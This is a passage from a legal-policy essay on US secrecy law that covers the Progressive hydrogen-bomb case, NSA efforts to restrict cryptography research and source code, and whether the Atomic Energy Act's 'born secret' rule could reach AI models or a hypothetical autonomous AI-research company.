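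The other limit was that the government's control stopped at the national border. Burr reports in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that American officials sought an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology secret, and that one has been in effect since 1960. The understanding did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology, which later spread to Iran and North Korea.

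## The Progressive case

In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials had long assumed that the born-secret rule covered private discoveries, but they had never asked a judge to enforce it against one. The magazine had a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors believed that nuclear secrecy mainly kept American citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and they wanted an article that would show this.

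### How the article came about

In 1978 the editors gave the job to Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force captain who had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent six months on it, according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Morland studied the Congressional Record, visited weapons factories and museums, and interviewed Energy Department officials. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents. He also had a political aim, as he described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland, 2005).

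In February 1979 the managing editor, Sam Day, sent a draft to several reviewers, including the four physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*. The physicists worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons, and knew no secrets about the fusion part of a hydrogen bomb. They found serious errors in the draft, and it gave none of the sizes or precise shapes a builder would need. But it contained plausible ideas that were new to them, and they could not tell how closely it matched a real warhead.

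One of the four, George Stanford, worried that the article would take away some of the bomb's mystique and so encourage research that nobody would otherwise have started. Day replied that mystique would not stop a government with the means and desire to build the bomb, and that its real effect was to keep the public ignorant.

Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the Energy Department. The department did not respond at once. On February 27 the magazine delivered the finished article to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

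According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979; 467 F. Supp. 990), the department's general counsel told the editors on March 1 that the article contained restricted data and asked them not to publish it. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

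Officials were pressing only one of the five claims a government can make, the claim to silence. The government already had hydrogen bombs, so it had no use for Morland's description of one, and it never claimed the article as its property. The lawsuit did not depend on the Energy Department's view that nobody can privately own weapon design information.

The government sued on March 8, and Warren temporarily barred publication the next day. That weekend James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four large newspapers to reassure them and discourage them from printing the article. When one editor asked whether he was concerned about the precedent or the article, Schlesinger said he was concerned about both and that either would be sufficient.

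### The test for a prior restraint

The government next asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block publication until the court reached a final decision. It had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that the country would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It also had to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint.

The main source for a national security exception to that presumption is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had barred a newspaper from publishing because of articles it considered defamatory, and the Supreme Court struck down the order. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that nobody would question a government's power in wartime to stop publication of troopship sailing dates or troop locations. The case did not involve military secrets, so his remark was an aside rather than part of the ruling.

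The Pentagon Papers case of 1971 did little to clarify the exception. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not justified an injunction, and all nine justices wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Justice William Brennan was willing to assume that a court could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but only if the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause it. Justice Byron White voted against the government partly because Congress had not authorised such an injunction.

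### The government's argument and the magazine's answers

The government's argument against *The Progressive* had four steps:

- Information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted data, whoever produces it.
- Someone who combines public facts can create a secret.
- Publishing the article would cause grave, direct and irreparable harm.
- The Atomic Energy Act authorises a court to forbid publication.

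The government relied on the born-secret rule to claim that the law covered Morland's own work. In a footnote to its brief, it argued that even his original ideas were restricted data, because Congress had wanted to keep such information secret until officials could assess it. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that, under this theory, the government did not have to prove that anyone had classified, leaked or stolen the information.

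The magazine answered that the act was unconstitutionally overbroad. It argued that Congress had a legitimate need to protect some nuclear information but had chosen "the most drastic means" by banning disclosure of everything that fit the definition of restricted data unless officials had specifically released it. The magazine also argued that the act was too vague, and noted that it makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose restricted data but does not mention publishing it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, two law professors who studied the act's history in 1973 had found nothing to show whether Congress meant to include publication.

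Warren rejected these arguments in a few lines, giving almost no reasons. He found that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case", and that its words covered publishing in a magazine. The phrase "as applied" limits what the finding can support, because a description of a hydrogen bomb is at the centre of the definition of restricted data, and critics worried more about information at its edges.

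The government admitted that some of the article's contents were already public. It argued that it could still censor public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. It said the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time.

The magazine relied on *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 appeals court decision about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. Heine had gathered his material from magazines, newspapers, trade catalogues, conversations with factory employees and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, then condensed it to show which aircraft the United States was building, where and how fast. The court overturned his espionage conviction because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same facts.

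*Heine* is a strong precedent on this point because Heine had compiled public facts for a hostile power, and the government claimed that compiling public facts could create a secret. But he was charged under the Espionage Act, which covers information relating to national defence. Restricted data stays secret until officials release it, so a court could accept *Heine* and still find that Morland's article contained restricted data.

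Warren thought that Morland's skill mattered because, even where the facts were public, Morland had needed to recognise the relevant ones, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Morland's success also supports the other side, because if a writer with a few science courses could work out the design in six months, a foreign weapons laboratory could presumably do so too.

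The House Committee on Government Operations interpreted Warren's opinion as based on how Morland had combined his information. But Warren also identified concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, so he did not have to decide whether an article made up entirely of public facts could be secret.

His main witness on that question was Hans Bethe, the physicist whose article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists and the magazine's expert, had used an article by Bethe to argue that the concepts were already public.

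The Secretaries of State and Defense told the court that the article would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. The magazine replied that the United States was not at war, that the government was guessing about the harm, and that other nations already had the information or could get it.

Warren agreed that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had missed a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions, and that nobody had noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test.

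He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine was an error someone could correct later, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Because of this "disparity of risk", he decided that the article was like the troop movements in *Near* and that the government had also met Stewart's test.

This reasoning lets the size of the possible harm make up for doubt about whether it would happen. Stewart and Brennan had asked for something close to certainty. Warren declared that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, but in his more detailed findings he said only that it "could" speed up another country's work. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that a country starting from Morland's article would still need a multibillion-dollar development programme. Any harm would therefore have been neither certain nor immediate. But Stewart's test is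 a poor fit for weapon designs, which may do their damage years after publication. A judge who applied it literally could hardly ever block the publication of one.

The Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions against people who are about to violate it, which gave the government an advantage it had lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. The government argued that judges should defer to Congress's decision. The magazine replied that Justice White had asked for authority that was "express and appropriately limited", and that the act was not express because it didn't mention publishing, and not appropriately limited because its definition was so broad.

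Warren called the statute the most vital difference between the two cases, but he added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without it. On that view, a government could silence the discoverer of something sufficiently dangerous without a born-secret law, as long as a judge believed its experts.

Warren was reluctant to issue the order. The Federation of American Scientists had urged him to let the two sides try to settle, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. He gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as mediators. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction on March 26.

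The press had been cautious at first. On March 11 *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but two weeks later it described the lawsuit as a case against free speech and free inquiry.

### The report on the library shelf

The government's claim of secrecy became harder to defend in the spring. On his second visit to the Los Alamos library, the student Dmitri Rotow, who was doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union, copied a weapons progress report known as UCRL-4725. That report and another, UCRL-5280, had both been declassified by mistake and had been open to the public for several years. The government agreed that UCRL-5280 contained all three of the concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

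The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. On June 15 he refused, in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (Warren, 1979). He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. Newspapers and magazines had published articles about the bomb since March, but he dismissed these as speculation, whereas Morland's was accurate and detailed.

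In the June ruling, Warren also explained that even in March he had thought two of the three concepts might already be public. The injunction therefore depended largely on the third.

His distinction between a deliberate and a mistaken release makes sense as a rule about officials' authority, since a clerk's error should not bind the whole government. It is less convincing as a reason to continue an injunction, which is supposed to prevent harm. A foreign scientist who had copied the report in the library would have learned the same things from it whether or not its release was valid.

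The magazine also tried to speed up its appeal, but in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court refused on July 2 to order the appeals court to hurry. The majority thought the magazine had given up any right to a faster hearing because it had delayed its own filings and not argued to the appeals court that an unconstitutional prior restraint required speed. Two justices dissented.

Three appeals judges heard the case on September 13. By then, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government had moved away from the Pentagon Papers standard and was arguing that the First Amendment did not protect technical information. The court never ruled on this much broader claim.

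### Charles Hansen's letter

By suing, the government revealed some of what it wanted to hide. Before the lawsuit, readers could not have known whether Morland's description was right. To win the injunction, the government filed public statements from experts who did know. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that the article correctly described the bomb's basic principles in general terms. Jack Rosengren, a consultant to the Energy Department, said that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design of American weapons.

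The Argonne physicists complained about these statements in a letter to Senator John Glenn in April. The Energy Department classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it. The physicists' complaint was fair, because the statements broke the department's own rule against confirming such articles. But without sworn evidence that the article was accurate, the government would have found it much harder to persuade a judge that publication was dangerous.

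Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. On August 27 he sent an 18-page letter describing his own design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he believed, had revealed secrets. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, he had not seen Morland's article.

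The department classified this letter too and warned the people it knew had received it. On September 15 a federal judge in California temporarily barred *The Daily Californian* from printing it. The next day the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, published the whole letter. Officials had not known that the newspaper had a copy.

On September 17 the government announced that it would stop trying to prevent publication. It said the letter had revealed the basic secrets in dispute, which made both lawsuits moot. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

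Hansen's success is limited evidence that a determined outsider could work out the design from public sources, because he wrote after six months of publicity, when the government had already confirmed that Morland was broadly right. His letter is better evidence of the limits of an injunction, which binds only the people named in it and those acting with them. The Atomic Energy Act also bound the *Press Connection*, but officials could not ask a court to stop a newspaper they did not know about.

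### What the courts decided

The case ended before trial. The published entry for the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, 1979), gives the outcome only as "dismissed".

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Could the government block the article until a final decision? | Warren said yes. His injunction lasted from March 26 until the appeals court vacated it on October 1. |
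| Does the Atomic Energy Act cover a private person's own work? | Warren applied it to Morland without expressly ruling on the born-secret rule. |
| Is the act too vague or too broad? | Warren said no, as applied to this article. No appeals court ruled. |
| Can public facts alone add up to a secret? | Warren was sympathetic to the idea but did not have to decide. |
| Did anyone commit a crime? | No court decided, because the government prosecuted nobody. |

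The Justice Department considered criminal charges for almost a year. On September 4, 1980, it announced that it would not prosecute anyone, and the parties settled what remained of the case. Warren released about 95 percent of the documents he had sealed. He refused to remove his orders from the record or to award costs, so the defendants had to pay their own legal expenses of about $250,000.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, wrote that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, while the House Committee on Government Operations called its value as precedent unclear. The committee's description is more accurate. Other judges can use the reasoning in a trial judge's preliminary ruling, but they do not have to follow it, especially when an appeals court has vacated the injunction. By dropping the case, the government avoided the risk that a higher court would reject the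 born-secret rule.

### Whether the law had worked

A House subcommittee held hearings on the government's classification of private ideas in February, March and August 1980. Energy Department witnesses would not discuss much of the case while the Justice Department was still considering prosecutions. The full committee made no formal findings about the case because the newly released court papers had not arrived when it finished its report.

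In a letter that June, the department still called the Atomic Energy Act "an effective legal mechanism for achieving Executive Branch goals in the litigation". Two judges had issued the orders it wanted, and it blamed the publication of the secrets on "unfortunate factual developments".

Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor, called the law "illusory". At the March hearing he told Sewell and Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, that the law had not suppressed the information and that nobody had broken it. Fygi would not concede the second point, but he declined to say who had broken the law.

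McCloskey then asked whether the department's key weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," Fygi answered. McCloskey suggested that officials were putting off a decision on prosecution to keep scientists quiet. Fygi replied that the delay might have that effect, but that this was not a deliberate policy.

The department was right that the act delayed publication of the article by about six months. No one knows whether the delay slowed any country's weapons programme, and the delay may have drawn attention to the subject. McCloskey was right that the act failed to keep the information secret. But "illusory" is too strong, because *The Progressive* obeyed the injunction and people could not be sure that the government would leave them alone.

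McCloskey doubted that any jury would convict a private citizen. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the state of mind the act requires, which is at least "reason to believe". The editors of *The Progressive* might have had more trouble than he thought, because officials had told them in person, before the lawsuit, that publication would help other countries build the bomb. They could still have argued that they reasonably disagreed with the officials, as several physicists did.

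The threat was more serious for government scientists, whom prosecutors could charge regardless of their purpose. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had given three affidavits in the case. In December 1979, three months after the government dropped the lawsuit, the laboratory began investigating whether he had mishandled classified information, partly because of what he had written in one of them. The following month, the laboratory's security manager wrote that the Energy Department had reportedly declassified what DeWitt had disclosed, and that some people thought this would make a successful prosecution harder.

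## Secrecy claims over cryptography and computer code

American officials tried to extend secrecy claims from nuclear physics to mathematics and software mainly in cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. For decades, it and its military predecessors did nearly all the country's serious cryptographic work. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, an Army patent board decided in 1937 that two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important even for a secret patent application. Congress paid him $100,000 in 1956 for income he had given up.

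University researchers ended this near-monopoly in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The NSA accepted that they had worked without classified material but still regarded the technique as classified. It had no obvious way to enforce that view, because the criminal law on codes covered only information already classified.

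### Two secrecy orders in 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computer data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, supported his work with a grant. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977, and on April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested.

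He first heard about the order by telephone, with several students waiting within earshot. He had to name the people he had given his technical report to, although his department may already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried about having to prove that he had not leaked his own work.

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, asked the NSF for help, and newspapers across the country reported the story. The Patent Office lifted the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in the open literature. He added that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The order therefore depended on Davida's choice to seek a patent as well as on his invention.

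Inman personally approved the other order, on a voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and his colleagues had designed. His staff disagreed about it. According to an internal NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's researchers nor the staff who protected American communications wanted the invention classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that many unclassified systems already used the same radio technique, spread spectrum, and thought it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman chose secrecy because he preferred to err on the side of national security.

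Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order that October. The agency had a weak technical case and a determined opponent, and either could explain why it backed down. Inman later complained that he had heard from Nicolai's lawyer and his publicist on the same day, and that the dispute had helped advertise the scrambler.

The NSA then began requiring a board of its most senior employees to approve any new secrecy order. It also reviewed its old orders and rescinded 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

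### The NSA's case for new powers

In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and the following January he made his case in a public speech. He feared that private researchers would discover and publish the NSA's methods for breaking foreign codes, and that foreign governments would then improve their codes. Researchers might also publish the principles behind America's own code machines, which would help other countries attack them.

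He admitted that the government had little power to prevent this. It could restrict exports, but he knew of no limit on publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States, and a secrecy order required a patent application. He wanted authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information.

Inman proposed to restrict only a "central core" of information likely to harm national security. The government would have to prove its case, obtain a court's approval and fully compensate anyone who lost money. These terms were more generous than those of either existing secrecy law, since a secrecy order does not require a judge's approval and the Atomic Energy Act provides no compensation for secrecy itself.

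Outsiders could not verify the claimed danger. Inman told Congress that the country had already lost valuable information through publications, but he would discuss the examples only with the intelligence committees. He also said that private researchers had so far found nothing new to the government, and that the NSA was more worried about what they might do in the next ten years. The House committee replied that hardly anyone could test such a claim.

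Hellman argued that the NSA had less to lose than it suggested. He wrote that only developing countries still lacked secure equipment, and that they were catching up. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the agency could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. He also argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak civilian codes because it was the most computerised country. Hellman was defending his own field, and the 4 percent could include the most important messages. But his point about civilian codes was strong, because banks were starting to move money by computer.

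### Influence through grants and requests

The NSA also tried to influence the field through research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none that covered research. One of the officials later said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but not on their security implications.

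In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, because he feared the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. His concern was reasonable, because an NSA grant might have removed the protection President Carter had given private research.

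The committee found no law that gave the NSA authority over private cryptographic research. It also found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

Polite requests sometimes worked anyway. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the committee that the NSA had caused three articles to be withdrawn. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken Germany's Enigma machine before the Second World War. An official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to cooperate but wanted a decent reason.

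### The Public Cryptography Study Group

After the Davida order, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Baum chaired its first meeting in March 1980. The members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel and representatives of the main mathematical and computing societies.

The NSA's counsel asked the group to accept provisionally and on faith that private research could endanger national security. In May the members voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, without yet deciding whether they wanted one. Deavours, who attended as an observer, objected that few members knew anything about cryptology.

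A draft plan that autumn would have asked authors to send the NSA their papers on a narrow range of subjects. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to block publication. The director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. The drafters described the plan as "largely, but not completely, voluntary".

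The group's final report, in February 1981, recommended a fully voluntary system, in which authors and journals could refuse to take part or ignore the NSA's advice. Davida dissented. Some researchers sent the NSA their papers for review, but Congress never made the system compulsory, so the agency gained early notice of some research without any new power to suppress it.

### The order on Fiat and Shamir

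In July 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on an identification scheme. It let a person or a smart card prove its identity without revealing the secret number the proof depended on. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order in January 1987 at the Army's request.

The inventors were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and had already described it at conferences. The order still required them to warn the Americans who knew about the work. Researchers protested, the NSA reportedly intervened on the inventors' side, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. The patent issued in 1988.

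The episode suggests that the NSA had learned from the Davida case but the rest of the secrecy system had not. It also showed that the government could withhold an American patent and threaten Americans who repeated the idea, but had little power over researchers at an Israeli institute.

### Export rules as a licence to speak

The government could also restrict publication through export law. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a licence to export items on an official list, which included weapons, code machines and unpublished technical data about code machines. Telling a foreigner about the data counted as an export, even if it happened inside the United States. Published information was exempt, but a footnote made authors responsible for obtaining any government approval they needed to publish, so an author could break the rules by publishing without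 it.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional engineering society that its members might break these rules by discussing their research. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel examined the rules in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, a May 1978 memorandum to President Carter's science adviser. It concluded that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists, because they required a licence to publish but lacked meaningful safeguards. The closest comparison its lawyers found was the Atomic Energy Act, whose controls no court had yet tested against the First Amendment.

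The opinion did not rule out all censorship. The lawyers wrote that a requirement to submit papers for review "might meet First Amendment standards" if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural protections. They were unsure whether the government would owe compensation for cryptographic ideas it had in effect taken, as it might take land by eminent domain.

The opinion had limited influence. The Justice Department did not publish it, and the House committee released it only in February 1980. Inman disagreed with it and said it did not bind the NSA. Also that February, the State Department announced that the footnote did not require authors to submit papers before publication. But the department still claimed control over some disclosures to foreigners, including algorithms (step-by-step procedures) with advanced uses in cryptography.

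A bill introduced that May would have gone much further by letting the Secretary of Defense forbid publication of information about listed items to prevent its export. Congress did not pass the bill.

In 1981 the State Department proposed narrower rules. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* advised that the government could require a licence when an exporter arranged to help a foreign company acquire or use technology, but warned that even the new rules could restrict protected speech in other cases. The office later explained that its view of such arrangements followed *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 appeals court decision about rocket and missile technology. The Constitution therefore gave stronger protection to a scientist addressing the public than to a company teaching a foreign customer.

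### Whether source code is speech

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A programmer can study it to learn a method, and a computer can translate it into object code, which the computer then runs. Export officials treated encryption code mainly as a tool. They let people export a printed book containing encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs.

Two academics challenged this approach. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, and officials told him he needed a licence. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The results of their challenges were narrower than the common summary "code is speech" suggests.

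| Ruling | What the court held | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, trial court, April 1996 | Source code is speech under the First Amendment. | The judge did not yet decide whether the export rules were valid. She ruled against them later. |
| *Bernstein*, appeals panel, May 1999 | The licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too few safeguards. | The panel did not hold that all software is protected, and left object code aside. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. |
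| *Junger*, trial court, July 1998 | Exporting encryption source code is not protected conduct, because people usually export it for what it does. | The appeals court reversed the decision. |
| *Junger*, appeals court, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. | The court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back because the government had changed them. |

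In a 1996 motion, Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, pointed out that the rules defined software to include algorithms, so they could restrict mathematics as well as finished programs. The trial judge in *Junger* took a different view, calling encryption software "especially functional rather than expressive", according to the Internet Library.

The *Junger* appeals court accepted part of each view. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it. National security could still justify a restriction if the government proved a real danger. Of the two appeals rulings, only *Junger* counted as precedent, because the *Bernstein* panel's opinion was withdrawn. *Junger* bound only the federal courts in four states.

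### What decided the outcome

The secrecy orders failed mainly because the information was already public. Davida's material was in the literature, Nicolai had used a familiar radio technique, and Fiat and Shamir had spoken at conferences. In each case the inventors could also complain publicly without revealing anything new. Foreign knowledge also weakened the NSA's position, most clearly in the Israeli case, but it was harder to measure because nobody outside the intelligence agencies could say which countries already had which codes.

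Commercial demand mattered later, but American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, too little to explain the retreats of 1978. By the late 1990s, online businesses needed strong encryption and American software companies feared losing sales to foreign rivals. Four months after the *Bernstein* panel's decision, the government announced that it would relax the rules, so the courts may have hurried a change that business already wanted. In January 2000 it let people post encryption source code online as long as they notified officials.

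The most important legal fact was that Congress had passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, so Inman had to ask for cooperation. The Justice Department's opinion made a new licensing system harder to defend, but it did not stop the NSA from seeking one.

A company that keeps its methods private has few of these advantages. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical satellite-imaging company, writes its submarine-finding method as a program and shows it to no one outside the company. Officials could not reject a secrecy order as too late, because the method would still be secret. A foreign company might have found the same method, but if it also kept the method secret, Larkfield could not prove this. Larkfield might have many customers, but they would be paying for submarine positions, so their demand would not be a reason to release the program.

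The First Amendment would help Larkfield less than it helped Bernstein. If the company sent its program privately to a foreign navy, the transfer would look more like the technical help in *Edler* than like a scientist's publication. Larkfield's strongest protection from a secrecy order would be that it had not applied for a patent. But such an order would do little to burden the company or help the government, since Larkfield was already keeping the secret for its own reasons.

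## Whether the existing secrecy rules reach an AI company

Ashcombe, a hypothetical AI company, has built a system that does AI research by itself. The system proposes ways to train better models, runs the experiments and keeps what works. Nobody outside the company knows that it exists. Neither the Invention Secrecy Act nor the Atomic Energy Act gives the government much of a claim over this system, though either could apply to part of what Ashcombe does.

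### A secrecy order needs a patent application

Ashcombe has little reason to seek a patent. The application would reveal its method to competitors, and a rival that copied it inside its own data centre would be hard to catch. Most leading AI companies have also chosen secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that much of the industry has kept model weights and training procedures secret since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Some observers pointed out that this secrecy began when models became worth money. As long as Ashcombe keeps its weights and algorithms secret, the Invention Secrecy Act does not apply.

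If Ashcombe did file and received a secrecy order, it could still run the system. A government worried about what the system might do would get a description of the method but no power to switch the system off.

Under the U.S. Code, if Ashcombe and the agency could not agree on Ashcombe's claim for compensation, the agency could pay at most 75 percent of the amount it considered just, and Ashcombe would have to sue for more. Ashcombe would have trouble proving a large loss while it was still profiting from the method.

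Federal funding would change the legal test for a secrecy order, but an order would still require a patent application. Federal research agreements commonly give the government at least a licence to use the resulting inventions. If that licence counts as a property interest, which has been unclear since 1951, the agency could obtain an order by deciding that disclosure "might" harm national security. But the test still covers only disclosure through the publication of an application or the grant of a patent. Federal funding would matter more under ordinary classification, which covers information that a company produces for the government.

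### The argument that a model can be born secret

The Atomic Energy Act does not depend on an application. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that it may already cover some AI models. (Both are at Princeton University, where Kylie Zhang studies AI and law and Peter Henderson is an assistant professor.)

They start from the rule that nuclear weapons information is restricted data no matter who works it out, so a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data. They cite the *Progressive* case to argue that this could be true even if the model only combined public facts. They conclude that there is a "high chance" of liability, that the attorney general could seek an injunction, and that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

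Under the U.S. Code, the offence applies to "whoever" has or controls restricted data and communicates, transmits or discloses it to "any individual or person". Software cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company communicated the data, even if no employee read the model's answer before the user did. That seems possible, because the company controls the model and chose to offer the service. The case is harder to make when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Users then produce the answers on their own computers, so the developer has transmitted restricted data only if the weights already contained it.

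Ashcombe's system has no outside users. If one of its AI agents sent a weapons calculation to another, no person would have received it. An employee who read the calculation would count as an "individual", but the government would still have to prove the required state of mind.

For someone with no hostile intent, that means "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson note that Judge Warren seemed to treat this as settled once he found that the article could do harm. They think a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had predicted the danger. Their example is Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

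This is the weakest step in the argument. Warren was deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, not whether anyone was guilty, and officials had already told the magazine's editors which article worried them and why. A general forecast about future models is poor evidence that a company had reason to believe a particular answer would help a foreign nation. The government could strengthen its case by warning the company that its model was giving out restricted data. If the company then changed nothing, it would be in much the same position as the editors.

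The rule may also discourage developers from testing their models for nuclear secrets, because testing may give them the knowledge that makes them liable, and they can plead ignorance if they never test.

### The whole model or some of its outputs

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. They think a model, or perhaps only the weights responsible, might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from its published weights. If a company keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

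This is a sensible way to decide which models are dangerous, but it fits the Energy Department's rules poorly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A filter makes the information harder to get out, but the weights still contain it, so on that reading a closed model's weights could be classified too. The company could probably keep them, since the department testified in 1980 that possession alone was not a crime, but sending a copy to an outside cloud provider might break the law.

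It would also be difficult to classify only the weights responsible, because a model usually spreads what it has learned about a subject across many of them. The legal result may depend more on where an answer came from:

| How the model arrives at its answer | Probable status of the answer |
|---|---|
| It repeats a fact that officials have declassified | Not restricted data |
| It repeats a secret that someone leaked | Still restricted data, because a leak does not automatically declassify it |
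| It assembles unclassified facts into a design | Officials may classify the combination |
| It works out a new weapon design | Restricted data from the moment the model produces it, on the government's reading |

In the last case, the weights enabled the model to find the answer but did not contain it, so there is little basis for calling the whole model secret. A developer may be unable to tell which row applies, or even whether the answer is correct, and people who know the secret may not confirm it.

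Read literally, the existing rules require anyone who intends to release material that "potentially contains" restricted data to have the Energy Department review it first. That could include a company about to publish the weights of a model that is good at nuclear physics. But the usual penalty for ignoring the requirement is an administrative sanction, which would have little effect on a company with no clearance or contract to lose. If the department tried to enforce the requirement against the general public, it would also face the First Amendment's presumption against prior restraints.

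If the department formally decided that a company's information was restricted data, the decision would also attract attention, because the department must publish a notice of it. The notice can omit the details, but it would still reveal that someone outside the government had found something worth keeping secret.

### Nuclear content and general capability

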